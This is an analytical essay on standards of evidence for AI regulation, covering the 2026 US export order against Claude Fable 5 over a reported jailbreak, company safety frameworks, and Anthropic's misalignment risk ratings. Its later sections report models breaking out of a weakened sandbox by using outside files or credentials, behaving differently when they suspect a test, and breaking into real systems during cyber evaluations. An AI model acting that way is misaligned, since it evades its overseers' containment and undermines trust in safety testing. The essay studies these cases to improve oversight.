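This is a good objection to that standard of proof, but not to giving developers the burden. The standard determines how often the party with the burden loses. If a developer must exclude every reasonable doubt, it will nearly always lose. If it must show that serious harm is unlikely under stated conditions, after outsiders have had a fair chance to find faults, some models could pass and others fail. Some supporters of the proposal prefer the term "burden of evidence" for this reason. A regulator would still have to say in advance what evidence is enough,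 because demands for more evidence could otherwise become a ban without a vote.

Strict rules might also delay a careful developer while a less careful one reaches the most powerful systems first. Within one country, a rule that applies to both might even help the careful company, which should find it easier to produce the evidence. But a company abroad, or one willing to ignore the law, would gain from its rivals' delay. International agreement would reduce that problem, though a regulator cannot assume it will happen.

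A required form of proof can also become less useful over time. If the law accepts only behavioural tests, developers will get good at passing them and may neglect training methods that would make deception less likely. A regulator could avoid this by letting developers rely on evidence about how they trained the model as well as on test results.

### When demands for evidence cause delay

The same question arises when a government wants to make rules. The people who want regulation usually have to produce the evidence, while the companies can wait. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting the standard of evidence too high in this situation makes the evidence harder to obtain.

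They quote several people on the other side. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a technology investor, would leave existing rules alone until researchers understand how much more risk AI poses than other computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to check the estimates against. Bommasani and 16 co-authors want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy".

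These reasons are serious because a rule aimed at the wrong danger can impose large costs without protecting anyone, and it is hard to tell whether a rule is working without measurements. Legislatures also struggle to repeal a rule once companies and officials have adapted to it.

Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is biased towards what companies disclose and what researchers can easily measure. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. A good record may also precede a disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch. By the method behind the rule of three, nine successes exclude only failure rates above about 28%. Even the whole shuttle fleet's 24 successful missions by then would exclude only rates above about 12%.

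They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used to delay regulation. The comparison justifies suspicion of the people making an argument, but does not show that the argument is wrong. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who wants more evidence as one group. They report that five of the 17 people who wrote the Bommasani article had business ties that it did not list, including a vice-president at Meta and the co-founders of several AI companies. Readers should have known about these ties, and could then have given the article less weight without ignoring it.

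Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing information.

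This leaves less disagreement than the rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for highly committal policy, and they too call for a registry, testing and incident reports, though without saying what regulators should do about them. The remaining dispute is over which measures impose a small enough burden to adopt early. Registration plainly does, but an independent assessment of every frontier model is much more burdensome, and Casper and colleagues are a little quick to put both on the same list of 15 low-burden measures.

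### A standard that depends on the decision

Criminal procedure requires stronger evidence for more serious steps. In the United States, police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to make an arrest, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. By analogy, an AI regulator could need little evidence to order more tests, more to allow a release, and still more to impose a lasting ban. The distinction between process and substantive rules supports the general idea, but this scale is an inference from criminal law, not an established rule for AI.

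Simple arithmetic gives a way to set the levels. Let *C* be the harm a restriction does if the model is safe, *L* the net harm it prevents if the model is dangerous, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. The restriction is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, if *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). The harm figures below are invented.

| Decision | Cost if the model is safe | Harm prevented if it is dangerous | Act if the chance of danger exceeds |
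|---|---|---|---|
| Order more tests | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Hold back the release for now | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Ban the model permanently | 300 | 100 | 75% |

On these figures, a developer seeking release would have to show at least a 91% probability of safety. The burden would fall on whoever wants the order, as under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a regulator seeking a permanent ban would bear it instead. The regulator should also have to explain why a renewable temporary hold would not be enough, because a hold prevents much of the same harm and allows for new evidence.

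If the harm in the last row were 10,000 instead of 100, a 3% chance of danger would justify a permanent ban. People who expect AI to cause human extinction and people who expect ordinary product failures could therefore agree on the formula and still set very different standards. A legislature would have to choose the figures, or at least the thresholds, because a regulator who chose them case by case could justify almost any decision.

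Low thresholds can also do harm when test orders are repeated. A regulator that needs only a 2% suspicion to order a test could order one after another and keep a safe model off the market for years. Each order should therefore name the doubt the test is meant to resolve and set a deadline, and further orders should require stronger grounds. The regulator should also normally tell the developer the basis for its suspicion, an issue that the US order against Claude Fable 5 raised in June 2026.

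Delay usually favours the developer of a model already on sale, as it favoured the Post Office. In such cases, the low threshold is most valuable if it covers records as well as tests. Under such a rule, reports of unexplained shortfalls from a few sub-postmasters would have been enough to obtain the error log, long before any of them could have proved that Horizon was at fault.

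## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5: acting on undisclosed evidence

Unlike the sub-postmasters, who had to answer figures from a system they could not examine, Anthropic held the model and the records when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But it could not be sure what evidence the government was relying on. The government acted about a day after hearing a warning, explained little, and withdrew its order eighteen days later. Much of the public record comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, who contradict one another.

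### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. American officials and the UK's AI Security Institute had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved the launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that the government did not object.

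The dispute then moved quickly:

- On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, meaning a way past a model's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon had already notified Anthropic. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.
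- On 12 June officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the models. At 5:21 pm in Washington, a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off worldwide.
- On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed off.
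- On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The two sides disagree even about what happened on the Friday afternoon, and a dated written notice would have settled most of that dispute. A White House official told POLITICO, in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), that the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that there was no begging, only a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat.

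### Who supplied which evidence

Nobody has published Amazon's report. Anthropic, the company under investigation, gave the fullest descriptions of the evidence in two posts: *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), from the day of the order, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from the day the controls ended.

| Source of the evidence | What it reportedly showed | How the public knows |
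|---|---|---|
| Amazon's report | Fable 5 identified several software flaws and once wrote code showing how to exploit one | Mainly Anthropic's account |
| At least five other companies | Concerns about the safeguards; details unclear | Unnamed officials and sources |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Its check of Amazon's findings gave officials "proof" | One unnamed White House official |
| Officials speaking to Anthropic | A possible narrow way past the safeguards, described only orally | Anthropic's account only |
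| Anthropic's tests of other models | All eight models tested could write the same exploit code | Anthropic's account only |
| Anthropic's tests of a new filter | It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic's account only |
| Tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models | The old and new safeguards were both "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic's account only |

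Every party in the table had something at stake. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Its warning is more credible because it was likely to damage that investment. But Amazon also builds AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and its cloud business would suffer from a wave of cyberattacks. The other five companies remain unnamed, and any rival among them would have gained from Fable 5's removal. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion, was preparing to go public, so it had a strong motive to call the finding minor. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models. Officials say that dispute played no part, but after forcing a popular product offline, they had a motive to defend their decision.

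Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and concluded "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She thought the model had done what defenders of computer systems need it to do. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic chose her and showed her the report.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most useful item in the table because it addresses what the bypass gave users that they couldn't get elsewhere. If eight other models can write the same code, that code doesn't show whether Fable 5's users could reach the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. A technique that gets an easy task past the safeguards might also work for a hard one. To find out, someone would have to try it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot. If testers tried 50 such tasks and got nothing useful from Fable 5, the rule of three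 would put the success rate on similar tasks below about 6%. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but gives no number of tasks or attempts.

The 99% figure has a similar gap. Even if every attempt failed, Anthropic would have needed about 300 attempts to support it, and it did not publish how many it made. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic answers that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and that it monitors usage to catch successful attacks. Both answers are reasonable, but an outsider would have to test them too. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Its introduction does not prove that the old safeguards were inadequate, just as a later repair does not prove negligence under Rule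 407.

CAISI's view could be the strongest evidence in Anthropic's favour. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so praise for the old safeguards would go against the department's interest. But the only public account of CAISI's view is one sentence, which Anthropic wrote when both sides wanted to end the dispute.

### The case for speed and secrecy

Anthropic's own warnings gave officials a reason to hurry, since a cyberattack can do its damage long before a hearing ends. Since April the company had kept its Mythos models from the general public because of the damage attackers could do with them. Officials had heard its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compare the technology to a nuclear bomb, and were baffled when he would not take Fable 5 down. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries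 could too.

There were also good reasons not to publish the evidence. A description of the bypass would have helped people use it. Confidential letters like Lutnick's are also a normal tool of export control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Neither reason justifies keeping the evidence from Anthropic, which already had the model and would have to fix the fault.

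The need to protect intelligence sources might justify withholding evidence. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations. If both reports are right, Amodei spent that Friday responding to only part of the case against his company.

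A senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Others complained that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything. The charge is relevant to whether the government could have relied on a voluntary repair. It is very weak evidence of how dangerous the bypass was, because a company that was right about the bypass might have seemed just as dismissive.

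### The critics' case

Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argues that people should be able to know the rules that bind them in time to comply. Anthropic had told the government about the release in advance and had said publicly that some jailbreaks were inevitable. It could not have known that finding one would be enough to shut the model down. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible but calls the letter "standardless".

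Frazier also wants the government to treat like cases alike. An official answered that no other model exceeded the level Mythos had set. Officials were looking at the power of the whole model, while Anthropic was looking at what this bypass had produced. The officials' comparison would justify more caution about Fable 5 in general. But if the concern was the specific output in Amazon's report, officials needed to explain why the same output from other models was acceptable.

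Some critics overstate the point. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has similar capabilities to Fable 5, but cites only a comparison of the two as coding assistants. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. This is some evidence that officials were worried about more than one company, although Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, received an order backed by criminal penalties.

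The central question in the dispute was what a narrow jailbreak proves. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government put the chance that Fable 5's safeguards were inadequate at 10% before Amazon called. Researchers would probably find some narrow jailbreak within a week either way, say 95% of the time if the safeguards were inadequate and 80% if they were adequate. Finding one would then raise the chance that the safeguards were inadequate only to about 12%. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, would be much stronger evidence. If researchers would find one 30% of the time with inadequate safeguards and 2% with adequate ones, finding it would raise the chance to about 63%. The government therefore needed to establish which kind Amazon had found, and the parties were still arguing about that when the letter arrived.

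### What rules of evidence would have asked

No rule of evidence prevented Lutnick from acting on undisclosed evidence. Most exclusionary rules don't apply to agencies, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for hearings and court review. The Constitution may still require some disclosure. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama, citing security grounds, ordered it to sell them. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and to answer it. A court might give less protection to a company's wish to serve foreign customers than to property it already owns, so what follows is mostly an inference about good practice.

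The first step would have been to disclose the evidence to Anthropic. The company had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but that was a poor substitute for being told. The department could have named the report, summarised what the other companies had said, and given the NSA's conclusion to a few people with security clearance.

A right of reply need not delay an urgent order. When the EU freezes assets under sanctions, for example, it may give its grounds at the same time or just afterwards. With a similar right, Anthropic could have replied in writing within a day or two and attached its test records. The phone calls with half a dozen officials left no agreed record of what anyone had offered or refused.

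The department would also have needed to test other models on the same tasks. In a letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard and what evidence it required before acting.

A neutral party should then have repeated the tests. The NSA was a doubtful choice because it had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5's release. Anthropic was no better placed to judge its own comparison. CAISI working with the UK's AI Security Institute would have been more credible. Members of Congress have since proposed licensing outside evaluators who might do such work.

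Written findings would have connected the evidence to the legal ground for the order. The letter cited a rule about the risk that foreign military intelligence services will use American technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported offensive abilities give the department's concern some factual basis, but that a worldwide restriction on this ground has no precedent.

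The decision to lift the controls needed findings as well. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Other developers cannot tell from these promises whether the government had decided that Amazon's finding was minor after all, or that it was serious and the new filter had fixed it, which a company that finds a similar bypass next year would want to know. In August the White House also decided not to publish the framework for its voluntary tests, including the criteria. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) criticises this decision because outsiders cannot check whether an approval means anything.

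### An immediate order and a prompt hearing

American law has long allowed officials to act first in an emergency and prove their case later. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city officials wanted to seize and destroy poultry they believed was rotten. The Supreme Court let them do so without a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and the officials would then have to prove that the food was unfit to eat.

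A similar procedure for Fable 5 might have worked as follows.

1. On 12 June the Commerce Department orders the models offline immediately. Its confidential letter identifies the evidence and the ability it fears.
2. By 14 June Anthropic's security staff have Amazon's report and a summary of any relevant intelligence, and have filed a written reply with their own test records.
3. By 17 June a neutral team has tried the bypass on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do, and has repeated Anthropic's comparison with other models.
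4. By 19 June an official who took no part in the original decision holds a closed hearing, at which the department must justify keeping the order in force.
5. The official gives both sides written findings and publishes a summary that leaves out the technique.

The government would have stopped the threat just as quickly, and would have learned within days whether the bypass gave access to anything more dangerous. Anthropic would have had a decision within a week, though not necessarily in its favor. It could also have proposed a narrower order at the hearing. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to a weaker model, so the company might have temporarily sent all security-related requests there and kept the service running for everyone else.

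The amount of evidence required could rise as the suspension continued. In the invented figures used earlier, holding back an unreleased model was worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded 9%. Withdrawing a model that people already rely on does more harm, and if it does twice as much, the threshold rises to about 17%. An untested report from a credible source might be enough for the first week, but the department should need retest results to extend the suspension into a second.

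The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government make a written finding before issuing any such order, send it to Congress within 48 hours, and let the order expire after 30 days unless new evidence supports a renewal. The time limits are sensible. But the government would have to find "broad, ongoing harm", so officials could not act on a dangerous bypass until someone had used it.

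Two bills from July 2026 would give developers different ways to challenge an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer request an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, and then go to court, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Rep. Lieu's office's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and require a decision within five days, with the order in force meanwhile. This process would be faster, but the request would go to the same Secretary who issued the order.

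A fair hearing might also keep companies willing to share bad news, because a company that expects a chance to explain a finding has less reason to hide it. After the shutdown, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might talk to the government less about possible vulnerabilities.

### Nuclear licensing hearings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has decades of experience with disputes in which a company holds most of the technical evidence. Under its long-standing hearing rules, which President Trump told it to streamline in 2025, the applicant for a reactor licence bears the burden of proof. To get a hearing, an objector must identify a specific defect, support it with facts or expert opinion, and show a genuine dispute on a point that could affect the decision. If a licensing board, usually a lawyer and two technical specialists, accepts the objection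 for hearing, the applicant must persuade the board that the objection is wrong.

Amazon's report would probably have met that first requirement, because it contained a demonstration that others could repeat, while an unexplained phone call from a competitor would not have. Once the report had met it, Anthropic would have had to prove that its safeguards were adequate. In June, by contrast, the law required no licence and the government was the party seeking a change.

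Contested reactor hearings can last for years, which would be far too slow for a model that its developer may replace within months. The commission's rule on emergency orders is a better fit. Under that rule, the commission can make an order effective immediately, and the company can ask a board to suspend the order's immediate effect by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The board can rule on that request before it holds the full hearing.

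### A shared scale for judging jailbreaks

When the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a common way to score the severity of a jailbreak, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal has four criteria:

- *capability gain*, or how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do
- *breadth*, or how many different offensive tasks it works for
- *ease of weaponization*, or how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
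- *discoverability*, or how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

In evidence law, a fact is relevant if it makes a point that matters to the decision more or less probable. The scale would help judge relevance by separating questions that the parties ran together in June, so that each disagreement would point to a test that could resolve it. Anthropic's tests of other models bear on capability gain. The claim in FOX Business's report that the jailbreak opened the model's full cyber abilities, which Anthropic disputes, concerns breadth. Other companies' reports of problems within days may bear on discoverability, if those companies found the same technique.

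The scale does not yet have a rule for combining the scores. If each of the four criteria is marked out of five, a jailbreak that scores five for capability gain and ease but one for the other two has the same average as a jailbreak that scores three on everything. Yet the first might let a single skilled attacker do something that no other tool allows. A regulator would do better to set a separate trigger for very high capability gain than to rely on an average.

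Capability gain also depends on what it is measured against. As rival models improve, the same jailbreak of a given model will score lower, even if it remains just as useful to an attacker. Every developer could then excuse its weak safeguards by pointing to everyone else's. Comparing rival models helps a regulator decide whether to single out one company, but the regulator also needs a fixed measure of what an attacker could do.

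The four criteria leave out how much damage an attack would cause and whether anyone is already using the jailbreak. Anthropic evidently considers both important, because its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The proposal also doesn't say who would assign the scores. In June, Anthropic would have scored capability gain low and officials would have scored it high, so they would still have needed a third party to run the test.

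## Company safety frameworks and the laws that require them

When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, neither side could cite a previously agreed rule on what a jailbreak proved. AI developers write such rules for their own decisions in their safety frameworks. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires the largest developers to publish and follow one. New York will do the same from January 2027, and European law has a similar effect. The frameworks settle many of the same questions as rules of evidence, though nobody drafted them for that purpose.

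### Three frameworks read as rules of evidence

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same basic design for their safety frameworks. Each company lists a few kinds of catastrophe, describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous in each way, and plans stronger safeguards as its models approach those abilities. The table follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. The companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ in detail.

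| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment? | A risk report is due every three to six months, with an extra analysis for a significantly more capable release and for some internal models | Plans to release a frontier model, or a large jump in the abilities of an agent used internally | Regular tests of its most powerful models, meant to give early warning |
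| What result counts? | A judgement that a model has crossed a threshold described in words | A judgement that its abilities are "High" or "Critical" in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | An alert on an early-warning test, then a judgement that the model has reached a "critical capability level" |
| Who weighs it? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal advisory group recommends, and the chief executive or a delegate decides | Internal governance bodies |
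| Who may object? | Staff, a trust that can call for outside review, and outside reviewers whose comments do not bind the company | Staff, the board, which may reverse a decision, and outside experts if the advisory group consults them | Mainly people inside the company, and outside experts if it consults them |
| What does it record and publish? | A public report with redactions marked, and a full version for at least 200 employees | An internal record of the group's reasoning, and published results that it may shorten or redact | Model cards and, for some models, a separate report |
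| May it change the rule? | Yes, if the board approves after consulting the trust | Yes, and it may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar ones | Yes, and it expects to |

None of the companies excludes any kind of evidence, so in that respect their frameworks resemble agency procedure more than a jury trial. But the companies judge their own products, while an agency usually judges someone else's. At Anthropic, the chief executive has a commercial reason to want a release and also has half of the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, learn of the decision afterwards, unless the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the risk, in which case they must approve it in advance.

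Anthropic also hires an outside reviewer about once a year to check that it followed its own procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", much like a quality assurance unit's review under Good Laboratory Practice. The reviewer would notice if a report were missing but would not be asked to judge whether a report's argument was sound.

The frameworks rarely specify a result that would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Until October 2024, Anthropic named particular tests in advance. It then switched to requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and its best tests changed too quickly for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons, but outsiders can no longer tell beforehand what would count as crossing a threshold.

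*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's findings from a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Of 16 participants working on a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission had ever scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model still made pervasive errors of judgement. Anthropic decided that it had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, which requires a model to replace the scarce experts such a project would need.

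Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. If the next model scores five out of ten and saves 30 working days, Anthropic could call this another modest improvement, and no outsider could use the framework to show that the description was wrong. Anthropic could have answered his question by setting a pass mark before the exercise, even while keeping the right to depart from it if it gave reasons.

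### A rule that the company can rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a policy that separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot promise alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

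GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's researchers also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still depend largely on self-reporting. A company's statement that a model "complied with our framework" is now weak evidence for a regulator unless the company also identifies the version and explains what that version required.

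Smaller changes can matter too. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The admission was against its interest and deserves credit, but Anthropic itself found the breach, judged that it posed minimal risk, and set the new deadline.

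The threshold for automated AI research is the most consequential example. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling the speed means making two years' normal progress in one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold each year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

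Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again on 8 July. Under the July text, a model does not cross the threshold if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The August risk report then assessed models as they stood on 15 July, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic's published reason for the revision is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has proved hard to define. A regulator could accept that explanation and still ask for the result under both definitions, just as Good Laboratory Practice requires the original of a corrected entry to stay legible.

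The definition also affects when Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a report. It must do so only if the report both covers a model that has crossed this threshold and contains redactions that would stop a reader from assessing its conclusions. The trust can ask for a review in other cases. Unless it does, Anthropic can find that a model is below the threshold without having to get an outsider to test that finding.

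Anthropic gave METR access anyway, so an outsider did test it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and one indicator implied 1.97. The company thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible.

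The public sentence may have been accurate, but a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" would be unlikely to guess that the factor was 1.97. A lawyer would therefore want the private sentence beside it, on the same principle as the completeness rule for partial quotations.

METR's larger study of Anthropic's research came out the same day. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that models were improving at roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Because these figures fall on both sides of the threshold of two, neither Anthropic nor a critic can prove which side the true figure is on. Whoever bears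 the burden of proof therefore fails, and the framework lets Anthropic decide who bears it.

### The "low" rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model having aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic worries most about models that do much of the company's work, because they would have opportunities to sabotage the training of their successors or the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe.

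The full argument for the rating is in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), and the system card for Mythos 5.2 updates it for that model. The August argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known faults should do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of what remained.

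Anthropic concludes that severe hidden misalignment in these models is "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how the company trained these models, and tests of how they behave. It judges that each line alone would support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

That step can be sound only if the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose a sceptic starts at even odds that the model has such misalignment, and each line of evidence is three times as probable if it doesn't. One line lowers the chance to 25%, and four independent lines lower it to about 1.2%. If the four provide only as much evidence as two independent lines, the chance is still 10%. Some overlap is likely here, because confidence in the earlier models presumably came partly from the same kinds of behavioural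 test, which those models might also have recognised as tests.

Anthropic has also raised its rating of this risk. Before August it called the risk "very low", although the summary of its June system card said "low" until the company corrected it to match the body of the document. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company changed the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic kept that rating for Claude Fable 5.1, then for Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026), and then for Mythos 5.2. A company gains nothing commercially by raising its own estimate of danger, so the change is good evidence that the ratings are sincere. They are still imprecise, and a regulator who wanted to compare "low" with a threshold such as the 9% in the earlier table would need a number or a range.

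A regulator could *admit* all of this material. If it applied Rule 702's requirements to the final claim, the company would have the most difficulty with the last requirement, reliable application to this model, because the August report covered models that existed on 15 July and Mythos 5.2 came later. An update that lists only the differences saves time, but small differences add up. If each of the three later models had carried 20% more risk than the one before, no single update would have looked alarming, but the risk would have risen by 73% overall. The regulator should therefore ask for a comparison with the July models as well as with the previous release.

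The weight the rating deserves depends heavily on tests of the model's behaviour. In one test, the model worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed environment it was not supposed to leave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic rates the new model's risk as "low", which is higher than the "very low" it originally gave Mythos 5, so the rating clearly depends on much more than this test.

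The model may also have behaved well because it suspected a test, as it said in 96% of cases in the UK government test described earlier. Anthropic's own audit linked such awareness to a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema adds that the system card's wording and incomplete results make it unclear even how common the awareness was. The August report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations. Until the company estimates how much awareness changes behaviour, a regulator should treat the 3.1% as a lower limit on what the model might do when it thinks it is unobserved.

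The incidents behind the August change bear on *provenance*. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cyber evaluations. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August only while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, seven months old.

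Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search with only a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. A better check would be to hide invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

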